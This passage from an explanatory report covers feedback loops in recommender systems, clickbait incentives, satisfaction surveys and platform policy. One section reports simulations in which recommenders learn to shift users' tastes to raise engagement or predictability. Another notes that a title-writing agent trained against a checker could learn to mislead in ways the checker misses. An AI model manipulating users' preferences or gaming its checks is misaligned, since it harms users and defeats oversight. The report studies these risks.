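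*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated this loop using Amazon purchase records and listening records from Last.fm, a music service. Simulated users took some items from a recommender's list and chose the rest themselves, and the recommender retrained on the results. Users' consumption became less varied over time under every recommender, although at the end of the simulation, those who relied more on recommendations could appear to have more varied tastes than those who relied on them less.

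When simulated users relied more on recommendations, the level of variety in their consumption changed, but it still declined over time, so the cause of the decline is somewhat uncertain. When these users chose for themselves, 80% of the options they considered were already popular or in their own history, so their consumption might have narrowed without much influence from recommendations. Experiments with real users have had mixed results on whether recommenders make consumption more or less varied.

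### Creators who copy and audiences who change

In the second loop, creators make more of whatever earned them views, likes and money. A creator who spends 20 hours on each video may need a week or more to complete one cycle, while an agent that rewrites titles every morning completes one in a day. Production costs, creators' own standards and competition when too many channels make the same video all slow this loop.

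The third loop involves the audience's feelings, habits and expectations. Feelings can change while someone is scrolling, but the change can fade. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that people who saw fewer hostile political posts reported about 5 points less anger while using their feeds, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. It detected neither effect after the experiment ended.

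Changes in whom people follow seem to last longer. For example, X users who started following conservative accounts through the ranked feed still followed them after switching to a chronological feed. An audience can also change without anyone changing their mind. If viewers who dislike lurid thumbnails leave, the recommender learns from those who stay. People's settled tastes and other sources of information weaken this feedback loop, which probably takes months or years to have much effect.

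### How a small advantage grows

Suppose that 10% of videos are sensational and that each reaches 10% more people than an ordinary video. In the next round, creators make each kind in proportion to the total reach it earned. If s is the share of videos that are sensational, the odds s/(1 − s) start at 1/9 and multiply by 1.1 each round. After n rounds,

s/(1 − s) = 1.1ⁿ/9.

The share passes half after 24 rounds, when 1.1ⁿ first exceeds 9 and the share reaches 52%. After 48 rounds it is about 92%. This can happen without any change in viewers' tastes or any preference among creators for sensational videos.

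Twenty-four rounds take less than a month at one round a day, and two years at one a month. A smaller advantage needs more rounds. At Upworthy, each negative word in a headline raised clicks by 2.3%. If reach rose by the same proportion, negative headlines would need 97 rounds to go from 10% of all headlines to more than half.

The next table adds boredom, distrust or a penalty to the original example. With boredom, the 10% advantage shrinks as sensational videos become more common and disappears when they make up 30% of the total. With distrust, viewers who feel misled turn against sensational videos after 12 rounds, and each one then reaches 5% fewer people than an ordinary video. With a penalty, the recommender cuts the reach of every sensational video by a fixed percentage.

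| What slows the loop | Sensational share after 24 rounds | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | Nearly all videos are sensational |
| Boredom | 27% | The share levels off at 30% |
| Distrust | 16% | Almost none are sensational |
| 5% penalty | 24% | Nearly all are, but the share passes half only after 50 rounds |
| 10% penalty | 8% | Almost none are sensational |

A penalty on sensational videos stops their growth only if it cancels their whole advantage, which here takes a cut of about 9.1%. A smaller penalty only slows the growth. Distrust helps only if viewers can tell which videos to avoid. If they stop trusting titles in general, ordinary videos lose reach too, so the odds of sensational to ordinary videos keep multiplying by 1.1, and sensational videos gain a larger share of a shrinking audience.

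The example assumes that sensational items start with an advantage, which isn't always true. In an exploratory analysis from the study that reranked hostile posts, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

### What likes teach people to post

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) looked for the second loop in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. It used software trained to recognise moral outrage, and checked whether people expressed more outrage after earning likes and shares for it. When this feedback doubled, say from 5 likes and shares per tweet to 10, people expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The analysis allowed for how often they tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets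 received.

The effect is small, and it wouldn't compound like the advantage in the 24-round example unless the feedback kept growing. It was also weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. People in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage to begin with but responded less to likes. They could see from their feeds that outrage was normal, so they had less to learn from feedback.

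Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 120 people each, because tweet histories can't prove that the likes caused the outrage. In the first, participants scrolled through a feed and then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to get as many likes as possible. Outraged tweets got more likes on average. Among people who had seen a neutral feed, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each choice. Among those who had seen an outraged feed, the odds rose by only 4%, but they had favoured outrage from the start.

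In the second experiment, participants who had seen a neutral feed received more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose them. Likes can therefore reinforce restraint as well as outrage. The researchers gave participants a reason to seek likes, so the experiments show that people can learn this way, but not how much they do when they have other reasons to post. The researchers also measured what people posted, not how angry they felt.

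Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* that readers tend to overestimate how outraged a post's writer is, especially if they spend a lot of time learning about politics on social media. This leads them to overestimate how acceptable hostility is in the group. They could well write angrier posts themselves to fit in, which would link the audience's loop to the creators' loop.

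### Publishers and parties after Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would change its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal company documents to describe the point system that followed. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook multiplied these points according to how the people involved were connected. The reported formula did not distinguish friendly comments from furious ones.

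That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while news videos and articles about animals struggled. One BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the shares and comments counted as significant, they would score as many points as 870,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

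Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

These accounts are good evidence that publishers and parties deliberately changed what they posted, since most people would rather not admit to doing so. They are weaker evidence of how much the content changed overall. The Polish figure is one team's own estimate, and BuzzFeed had a reason to complain because it had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. But that count began with clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking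 changed, so the conflict itself could explain the rise.

Feeds can also become more political without anyone writing differently. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that Facebook's 2018 feed change filtered out many non-political, low-engagement posts from Pages (the public profiles of organisations and publishers). Political posts probably survived because they start discussions. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) suggests that the change may also have led people to engage with more low-quality and one-sided news, but this is an interpretation of engagement data, not a test of cause and effect.

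A Facebook spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. He was surely right, but he didn't answer the narrower complaint that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts.

Facebook was slow to dampen the loop, partly because the new ranking was slowing a decline in comments, which was one of its aims. In spring 2020, the company stopped boosting civic and health posts based on the comments and shares they were likely to get as people reshared them. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. Zuckerberg said he was open to testing a broader version, but not to launching it if it caused too large a drop in the interaction Facebook was trying to increase. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares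 to rank political posts higher. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) links later ranking changes to a fall in how much news people saw. The main corrections took two to three years, although publishers had noticed the new incentives within months.

### A game of quality and clickbait

The 24-round example treats every video as either sensational or ordinary, but a well-researched video can have a lurid title. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse a game in which each creator chooses how much of both to put into one item. Quality makes the item better for viewers and clickbait makes it worse, but both raise engagement, and clickbait is cheaper. In a simple version with quality q and clickbait g,

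engagement = q + g

value to the viewer = 1 + q − g

cost to the creator = q + 0.1g.

The platform considers only items worth at least zero to the viewer, because nobody would watch the others, and recommends the one with the most engagement. The creator of that item earns 1. The table shows how a creator can reach each of three levels of engagement with the least effort.

| Engagement | Quality | Clickbait | Cost to creator | Value to viewer |
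|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.925 | 0 |

A creator first adds clickbait, because it takes little effort, until any more would make the viewer leave. After that, more clickbait drives the viewer away unless the creator also adds quality, so the two rise together. The creator of the Mill Street video, for instance, might pay for drone footage of the crack and then use a more exaggerated title than viewers would have tolerated without it.

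If the platform instead recommended items at random from those worth watching, creators would have no reason to improve quality or add clickbait, and the viewer would get a plain item worth 1. Ranking by engagement leads creators to make better items, but competition also leads them to add so much clickbait that viewers end up worse off than with random recommendations.

This result assumes that even an item made with no effort is worth something to viewers, and that all viewers tolerate clickbait equally. If the first assumption fails, both rules leave viewers with nothing. For two groups of viewers with different tolerances, Immorlica and colleagues found that engagement ranking served people better than random recommendations in some cases and worse in others. It did better when the groups' tolerances were fairly close.

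Ranking by quality alone would remove the reward for clickbait. When viewers differ widely in their tolerance for clickbait, quality ranking can even produce more engagement than engagement ranking does. Engagement ranking leads each creator to target one group, so creators have fewer viewers to win and invest less. However, platforms can't observe quality directly.

When viewers are alike, the average quality of what they watch falls as clickbait becomes more expensive to produce. Suppose a creator spends the whole prize of 1. If clickbait is free, all the money can go into quality, and the video has a quality of 1 and 2 units of clickbait. If each unit of clickbait costs 0.5, the creator can afford a quality of only 0.33, with 1.33 units of clickbait. By the same logic, AI tools that make titles and thumbnails cheaper would leave creators more to spend on the videos themselves.

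That conclusion is hard to apply to false titles, because viewers in the game know what an item is worth to them before they watch it. In the game, a viewer could never click on a picture of a collapsed bridge and then learn that the bridge was still standing.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in tweet ratings from Milli and colleagues' research, measuring clickbait by anger and quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, since likes are themselves a form of engagement and people might like angry tweets more, whatever their quality.

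### When finding quality takes effort

Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, drop the assumption that viewers can recognise quality without effort. In their model, each creator makes either a good item, which takes effort, or a poor one, which takes none. Each viewer either spends effort searching for good items or watches at random. Creators earn the same for every view, and both groups gradually switch to whichever strategy gives them a higher payoff.

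Suppose there are m items, viewers have time for a share σ of them, and a good item is worth b more to a viewer than a poor one. If searching costs c, good items always disappear when

mσ(1 − σ)b < c.

With 20 items, time to watch half of them, and b = 1, the left side is 5. If the effort of searching is 10, viewers stop searching and creators stop making good items. The factor 1 − σ is there because someone with time to watch nearly everything gains little by choosing.

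If b is 3 and searching costs 2, the left side is 15 and good items can survive. In one example with these values, the model has a stable state in which about 93% of creators make good items but fewer than 4% of viewers search for them. A few selective viewers are enough because their views go only to good items. If quality falls, searching becomes more worthwhile, so more viewers search and quality recovers. These swings get smaller over time. But a market that starts with almost no good items and almost no selective viewers can still collapse.

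In Chujyo and colleagues' model, good and poor items compete, whereas in Immorlica and colleagues' game the best items also have the most clickbait. The two models also imply different remedies. Paying creators more doesn't change the condition for collapse in Chujyo and colleagues' model, because it depends only on how much viewers gain by searching and how much effort searching takes. They tentatively suggest that generative AI could push platforms towards collapse by making good items harder to find among all the others. Their paper contains no data, and it would be difficult to measure either the gain or the effort on a real platform.

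### How a recommender might gain by changing its viewers

The third loop raises a more speculative worry, that a recommender could do better by changing people's tastes than by serving them. Suppose it correctly predicts 90% of clicks by people who only watch arguments and 60% by people with mixed tastes. If the audience is split evenly, its accuracy is 75%. If the share who only watch arguments rises to 80%, its accuracy rises to 84%, although it is no better at predicting either group. That share could rise because people's tastes narrowed or because those with mixed tastes left.

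A recommender trained only on the next click has no incentive to make its users more predictable, because the benefit comes later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed how the incentive can appear without anyone changing the stated goal. They simulated a news recommender that learned to predict clicks, then added a second layer of training that ran 20 copies of it side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. A copy that happened to make its users more predictable was more likely to survive.

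With the second layer, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner. The simulated users were programmed to become more interested in whatever kind of article appeared at the top, so the experiment can't show that real users would change. It shows only that selecting recommenders by later results can increase a change that is already possible. A remedy that moved recommenders between groups of users worked in simpler tests but not in this one.

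*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a short-sighted recommender with one trained to maximise engagement over a longer period. The simulated users chose more consistently when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. The table shows how well the chosen items matched users' tastes at the time and their initial tastes.

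| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender optimised for long-term engagement earned the most engagement by giving people things that they wouldn't originally have valued. The one optimised for immediate engagement pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly, so a recommender can do harm even without planning ahead. Penalising shifts in users' tastes largely prevented them but reduced engagement by about 30%.

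A change in taste isn't necessarily bad. Someone who discovers engineering through the Mill Street videos may be glad they did, even though a score based on their old tastes would rate the videos worthless. Carroll and colleagues therefore also compared people's tastes with how they would have developed under random recommendations, and the long-horizon recommender did worst on that measure too. The researchers chose a setting where manipulation would be rewarded, and acknowledge that real people's preferences are more complicated.

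### Evidence from working recommenders

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted or manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice, and this still appears to be true. Some of the conditions for such influence exist. Kuaishou has trained a recommender to bring people back sooner, so at least one platform has optimised for more than the next click. YouTube's AI agents keep changes to its ranking model that do well in live tests, which resembles the second layer in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. On X, the ranked feed changed whom people followed.

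None of this evidence shows that a recommender changed people because doing so improved its results. Kuaishou's experiment measured how soon people returned, but not whether their tastes had narrowed. The changes on X could be a side effect of ranking, with no benefit to the recommender.

A platform could test this by randomly assigning people to a short-sighted or a long-horizon recommender for several months, then showing both groups the same randomly chosen videos. If the long-horizon group's choices had become narrower and easier to predict, the recommender would have changed their tastes. To find out whether that change raised engagement, researchers could then check how much of the long-horizon recommender's extra engagement came from the people whose tastes had changed most.

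## Ways to reduce the pressure

A platform can reduce the reward for sensational or misleading content by changing what its recommender optimises for. It can also restrict what editing agents publish, or refuse to pay for some kinds of video. Governments can also regulate the platform. Ranking changes have the most evidence, because platforms test them on real users.

### Training a ranking model on a few survey answers

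To rank videos by satisfaction, a platform first has to ask viewers whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou does this. It displays the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" in a small box under a playing video, and the viewer can tap Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain. Kuaishou shows the question on only about 0.5% of views because it interrupts people, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so a video with 3,500 views, like the one about the Mill Street closure, would probably get none.

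A model can still estimate satisfaction with that video by learning from answers about others. For each answer, it receives information about the viewer, the video and what the viewer did, and estimates p, the probability that the viewer was satisfied. If y is 1 for a satisfied answer and 0 for a dissatisfied one, a standard way to train the model is to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

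over all the answers. The model can then estimate p for every viewer and every candidate video, and the ranking formula can give this estimate a weight, as it does for predicted likes. In the earlier example with a high weight on comments, the rival video of two guests arguing beat the bridge video by 0.41 to 0.40. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of viewers would be satisfied with the bridge video and 60% with the argument. Adding satisfaction with a weight of 0.1 puts the bridge video ahead by 0.48 to 0.47.

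These predictions are rough. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that one platform's predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. But if the predictions and answers both follow a bell-shaped distribution, the 10% of videos with the highest predictions would average 0.35 standard deviations more satisfaction than videos in general. That could make a noticeable difference over thousands of recommendations.

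A further difficulty is that a model trained on billions of clicks can easily ignore a few survey answers. Li and colleagues gave the answers a separate small set of weights and their own expert network. They then used these to adjust the main ranking model with a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that engineers developed to train language models on people's choices. For a video x⁺ that satisfied a viewer and a video x⁻ that didn't, the standard method minimises

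log(1 + e^(−βd)), where d = log[π(x⁺)/π₀(x⁺)] − log[π(x⁻)/π₀(x⁻)].

Here π is the probability that the model being trained would recommend the video, π₀ is the same probability under an older reference model, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. If β is 1 and the two models give the same probabilities, the loss is 0.69. Doubling the trained model's probability for the satisfying video, without changing the other video's, lowers the loss to 0.41. Kuaishou's recommender updates continuously, so a fixed reference would soon be out of date. Li and colleagues replaced it with the network that learns from the surveys.

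### Who answers the survey, and when

People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a video's viewers are satisfied, and 2% of the satisfied ones answer but only 1% of the others do. Two-thirds of the answers will then be positive. A platform can correct for this by giving more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond, but it has to estimate how likely each person was to respond.

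Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched for at least 7 seconds or reached the middle of the video. This excludes people who have barely seen it, but also anyone who feels tricked by the opening and leaves at once. Someone who answers after 7 seconds can't know whether the presenter will explain the crack. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy, as with the AI headlines in Google Discover.

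The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Staff at the workshop had found that asking whether a post makes you angry produces different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. They also said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

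### What platforms gained and lost

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using predicted survey answers. Many also used quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is watching, for example by how much it resembles clickbait. The table shows four experiments that *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* collected from internal documents and published accounts.

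| Change to ranking | Effect on content or survey answers | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Not reported | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, but above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed several quality scores, including those for clickbait, for some users | Not reported | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month, but overall activity lower after two years |
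| Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey | Views of misinformation down 12% in 15 days | Not reported |
| Facebook predicted which posts people would dismiss or dislike | "Worth your time" ratings up 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content down 8–10% | Not reported |

The first two rows suggest that clickbait increases engagement at first but reduces later use. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. A test that short would have shown what YouTube lost by demoting tabloid-style videos, but not what it later gained. The Facebook result is harder to interpret because the company removed several scores at once, although those for clickbait and for websites full of ads had the largest effect.

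Newer results also suggest that using satisfaction signals needn't reduce engagement. Li and colleagues report that their system improved satisfaction metrics in live tests and that Kuaishou's researchers put it into regular use. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a correction for bias in satisfaction data. Adding it to Li and colleagues' system for a week increased viewing, likes, comments and return visits. The paper calls these "user satisfaction metrics", but they all measure engagement or user retention. So although the test is good evidence that the correction did no commercial harm, it only weakly supports the claim that people were more satisfied.

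*MTRec* (2025) reports a larger gain. A model that inferred satisfaction from behaviour raised average viewing time by about 7% on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. However, the comparison model was trained only on clicks, an approach YouTube dropped in 2012, so a platform with a more modern ranking formula would probably gain much less.

Companies have more reason to publish tests of changes that raised both satisfaction and engagement than tests of changes that raised satisfaction but lost them money. The published tests therefore show that satisfaction and engagement can rise together, but not how often they conflict. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them.

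Surveys about a whole platform are even harder to use than surveys about single items, because most ranking changes move them too little to measure. An exception was Facebook's 2018 change to reward "meaningful social interactions", which raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Publishers and political parties complained at the time that the same change rewarded divisive posts, so users can report being slightly happier with a feed while creators learn to make worse material for it.

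### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues also worked out what a Twitter feed would contain if it ignored engagement. They used each participant's ratings of tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds to select the ones that person most wanted to see. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed.

A possible side effect was an echo chamber, since people were less keen to see tweets from the other political side. Some of those tweets were hostile and not worth keeping, but others may have been ordinary disagreement. The researchers built this feed from ratings they had already collected and didn't ask anyone to use it, so they didn't measure how much engagement a platform would lose. A platform also couldn't ask about every tweet, so it would have to predict most of the answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the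 feed would change much less.

Recommendation systems can offset the echo chamber by favouring posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with engagement from politically diverse users tended to be of much higher quality and involve less bullying than comments that appealed to one side. Twitter used a similar method to choose which user-written corrections to display under tweets, and its researchers found that people rated the selected corrections more helpful. The method probably works best for political posts, because a false claim about something like how engineers repair steel beams might appeal equally to the left and the right.

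### Feeds that users describe in words

People could also tell the recommender directly what they want. In late 2025, YouTube began testing Custom Feeds, which let people describe the videos they want on their home page. Someone might ask for "engineering videos that explain how things work, without dramatic titles". Because a language model can interpret requests like this, viewers can be far more specific than a fixed menu of topics would allow, and they can reject sensational framing without waiting for the platform to penalise it.

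The main obstacle is that few people use such controls. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users used any control other than following accounts. One had increased participation as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find. Workshop participants thought language models might help, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

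Defaults make a large difference. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn this setting on themselves. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Custom Feeds require people to write a request, so they are unlikely to change what most creators compete for. Even when someone requests engineering videos, the recommender could still put the one with the highest predicted watch time first.

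### Checking an agent's claims before a test

Ranking changes affect every creator at once, but the developer of an editing agent can act without them by having the agent check each title against the video before any viewer sees it. The agent would list the claims a reasonable person would take from the title, then look for a passage in the transcript that supports each one. For example, "They KNEW it would collapse" implies that the bridge collapsed and that someone expected it to. If the transcript supports neither claim, the agent rejects the title or asks the creator.

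An image model can describe a thumbnail and compare it with the footage. A picture of the bridge lying in the river should fail this check, because no frame shows that. Omissions and false emphasis are harder to catch. The *Like Father* image that Netflix showed some Black viewers would pass, since both actors appear in the film.

This check reduces engagement in two ways. First, it leaves the agent with fewer titles to choose from. Suppose an agent writes five titles whose click-through rates average 3.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the rates follow a bell curve, the best of the five will average 3.85%. If the check rejects two at random, the best of the remaining three will average 3.75%, or about 2.5% fewer clicks. The agent can make up for this by writing more titles until five pass. Second, the check gives up any extra clicks that a title would have won by being false,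 which is its purpose.

The check will also make mistakes, and the test that follows can magnify them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 titles are false, and the checker catches 90% of those but wrongly rejects 5% of the accurate ones. It passes 760 accurate titles and 20 false ones, so 2.6% are false. If a false title is twice as likely to win its test as an accurate one, about 5% of the winners will be false. Training the agent to get past the checker would probably make this worse. A model trained against the probe in El and Zou's experiment, which looked only for unsupported figures, could learn to mislead without numbers. A sensible design would check the winner again with a different method before showing it to everyone.

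A check against the source can't detect an error in the source. If the creator says in the video that inspectors ignored the crack for a decade, a title repeating the claim will pass whether or not it's true. For news, health or safety content, the agent would have to consult other sources or ask a person who can.

Researchers have tested parts of this process, such as the limits on rewriting in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* and El and Zou's AI judge. No published experiment appears to have added such a check to a live editing agent and measured the resulting loss of clicks or watch time. The figures above are only illustrative.

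### Later outcomes and human approval

An agent could also check the next day whether viewers still think well of a video, by asking them whether it matched its title or recording whether they return to the channel. This would catch some misleading titles that pass a watch-time test because viewers stay for a while.

But few channels have enough viewers for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in satisfaction from 80% to 75%, a test needs about 1,100 survey answers per version. At Kuaishou's response rate, that takes at least 11 million views per version. Return visits supply more data because the platform can record them for every viewer without a survey. Even so, detecting a fall in the return rate from 80% to 79% takes about 25,500 viewers per version, but the Mill Street video had 3,500 views.

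Platforms could avoid this problem by evaluating types of title instead of individual titles. YouTube could compare thousands of tests in which one version withheld the main fact and another stated it, then see which version's viewers came back more often. An agent could use the result as a rule for every channel. This would take time, since YouTube's experiment with tabloid-style videos took longer than three weeks to show a gain.

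Human approval is slower still, but a person can notice things that no metric covers. The creator of the bridge video, for example, knows that the bridge is standing. Approving three thumbnails takes a minute, but approving a new title every morning for each of 200 old videos takes 50 minutes a day at 15 seconds each. Most people would soon stop reading carefully. The agent could reduce the work by asking only about titles that add a claim, and by quoting the transcript sentence that supports the claim. Meta didn't report how well approval worked for AdLlama, so there is no good estimate of how well it works at scale.

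### YouTube's rules on which channels it pays

YouTube's payment rules address cheap, mass-produced videos more directly than its ranking does. In July 2026, the company divided what it had called "inauthentic content" into three categories. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said the categories explain existing policy rather than introduce a new one, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube's Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*.

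| Category | Examples that YouTube won't pay for |
|---|---|
| Generic or repetitive content | Slideshows with little commentary, or characters who meet the same situation again and again with the same outcome |
| Unsatisfying or off-putting content | Repeated scenes of animals in exaggerated distress, unrelated AI clips joined together to shock, or realistic images of a disaster that never happened |
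| AI personas on sensitive topics | An AI "doctor" giving diagnoses, or AI podcast hosts giving investment tips |

TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) reports that the changes took effect on July 16 and don't ban AI-generated videos. Creators can still use AI to edit a script or illustrate a character they invented. Halprin said that for most purposes it doesn't matter whether a video was made with AI, computer graphics or neither.

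Under the policy, videos should also be made for viewers' enjoyment or education, not for "the sole purpose of getting views". This comes close to banning pure engagement optimisation, but it is hard to enforce because a creator's purpose isn't visible. A creator who makes twenty near-disaster videos because an AI tool identified the theme as an outlier may only want views, or may also be interested in the subject. In practice, reviewers have to judge the videos themselves.

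YouTube's reviewers judge a channel as a whole and can't watch everything on it. YouTube says they may focus on the channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, those with the most watch time, and details such as titles and thumbnails. The number of times viewers have flagged a video makes no difference. This approach works well for assessing automated channels, whose videos resemble one another, but it gives the owner of an otherwise respectable channel little reason to worry about one misleading title.

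It isn't clear how far the rule on AI personas extends. The written policy covers AI personas that pose as human experts on topics "such as" health, law, finance or politics. Structural engineering isn't on that list, although an AI "structural engineer" who wrongly assured viewers that the Mill Street bridge is safe could also get someone hurt. It is also unclear whether the AI newsreaders on the war channels that DFRLab investigated would count as experts.

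Loss of payment matters most to publishers who depend on it. In the earlier example, an automated video cost $2 to make and earned $5 on average, so YouTube would have to remove more than 60% of those earnings to make the business lose money. The owner of a suspended channel can appeal within 21 days and reapply after 90. A publisher who can start a new channel cheaply may treat suspension as a business expense. However, YouTube forbids using other channels to get round a suspension, and the higher threshold for new channels from February 2027 will add to the cost of starting again. Payment rules have much less effect on someone who publishes false war news for political reasons or earns money from sponsors.

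YouTube went further with music on December 4, 2026, when it announced that fully AI-generated songs would no longer receive a share of subscription revenue (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). They can still earn money from ads. The distinction makes sense because subscription money comes from a shared pool, so paying AI songs leaves less for human musicians. YouTube has also been recommending low-quality AI music less often. Other services are stricter. Tidal, for example, planned to ban fully AI-generated music from December 9.

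### Rules on misleading titles and thumbnails

Payment rules leave a video online, but YouTube can remove one whose title or thumbnail deceives people. In December 2024, YouTube (2024) announced stronger enforcement against "egregious clickbait", where the title or thumbnail promises something the video doesn't deliver. One example was a title saying that the president had resigned, on a video that never mentions it. Enforcement began in India and focused on breaking news and current events. At first, YouTube removed videos without penalising the channel, and a spokesman said other countries would follow within months, Fast Company Middle East reported.

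YouTube's *Spam Policy* now prohibits "malicious clickbait", such as a video titled as a full sports match that shows only a clip. YouTube may remove the video and issue a warning or a strike, and three strikes within 90 days can end a channel. The policy also prohibits using AI to produce large numbers of similar videos with minimal changes.

These rules can catch cases that watch-time tests miss, because a title can break them even if viewers stay to the end. A thumbnail showing the Mill Street bridge lying in the river would be a violation if the video was about a repair, at least if a reviewer considered it malicious. But the rules only require the title and thumbnail to match the video, even if the video itself is false. If the creator made a video falsely claiming that the bridge had collapsed, the thumbnail would match it. YouTube would need a different rule to act against that video,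 such as the payment policy's mention of fake disasters.

The 2024 announcement also said that enforcement would prioritise new uploads. That was reasonable when creators seldom changed old titles, and it gave them time to adjust. YouTube now has an agent that suggests new titles for old videos, so an old video can be given a new, misleading title. A rule for editing agents would have to apply each time a title changes.

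### Human creators caught by enforcement

Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube removed 16 channels in January 2026, with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. The removals were large enough to worry publishers, but small compared with the more than 63 billion views of the 278 AI-only channels in Kapwing's count.

Constantin reports that the people complaining include "faceless" creators, who make their own videos but never appear in them. They say YouTube's recommender has started to favour presenters who appear on camera. Faceless creators typically use narration over illustrations or existing footage, as many AI channels do. Their complaints don't prove that the recommender treats them unfairly, since channels lose views for many reasons and outsiders can't see the ranking formula. But a system that looks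 for signs of automation could easily misclassify their videos as AI-generated.

YouTube has also been testing a survey in which viewers rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video seems like AI slop. Critics doubt that viewers can recognise it, and some suspect that Google will use the answers to train its own video models.

The doubts about the survey's accuracy are reasonable. Suppose 10% of faceless videos are AI slop, and viewers recognise 80% of those but also mistake 15% of human-made videos for slop. Out of 1,000 videos, they would correctly flag 80 as slop and wrongly flag 135. Averaging many viewers' ratings would remove random mistakes, but not mistakes that most viewers share, such as assuming that a flat voice is synthetic. The survey would do less damage if YouTube used it to choose channels for human review instead of automatically lowering their reach.

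A survey about slop also measures something different from a survey about satisfaction, because someone may recognise that a video of a cat fighting a bear is AI-generated and still enjoy it. Halprin's explanation of the payment rules suggests that YouTube cares more about whether a video offers something of value than about how it was made. Asking viewers directly about value would fit that aim better.

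### What the law can reach

No major law yet specifies what a platform's recommender should maximise for adults. The table compares the rules that come closest to doing so with those that deal only with deception or harm to minors.

| Law or case | What it can change | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Recommender design, where a large platform hasn't dealt with serious risks | Adults and minors |
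| Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative and addictive features | Consumers, with extra rules for minors |
| New York and California laws passed in 2024 | Personalised feeds shown without a parent's consent | Minors |
| Los Angeles verdict of March 2026 | Damages for harmful design | A woman harmed as a child |
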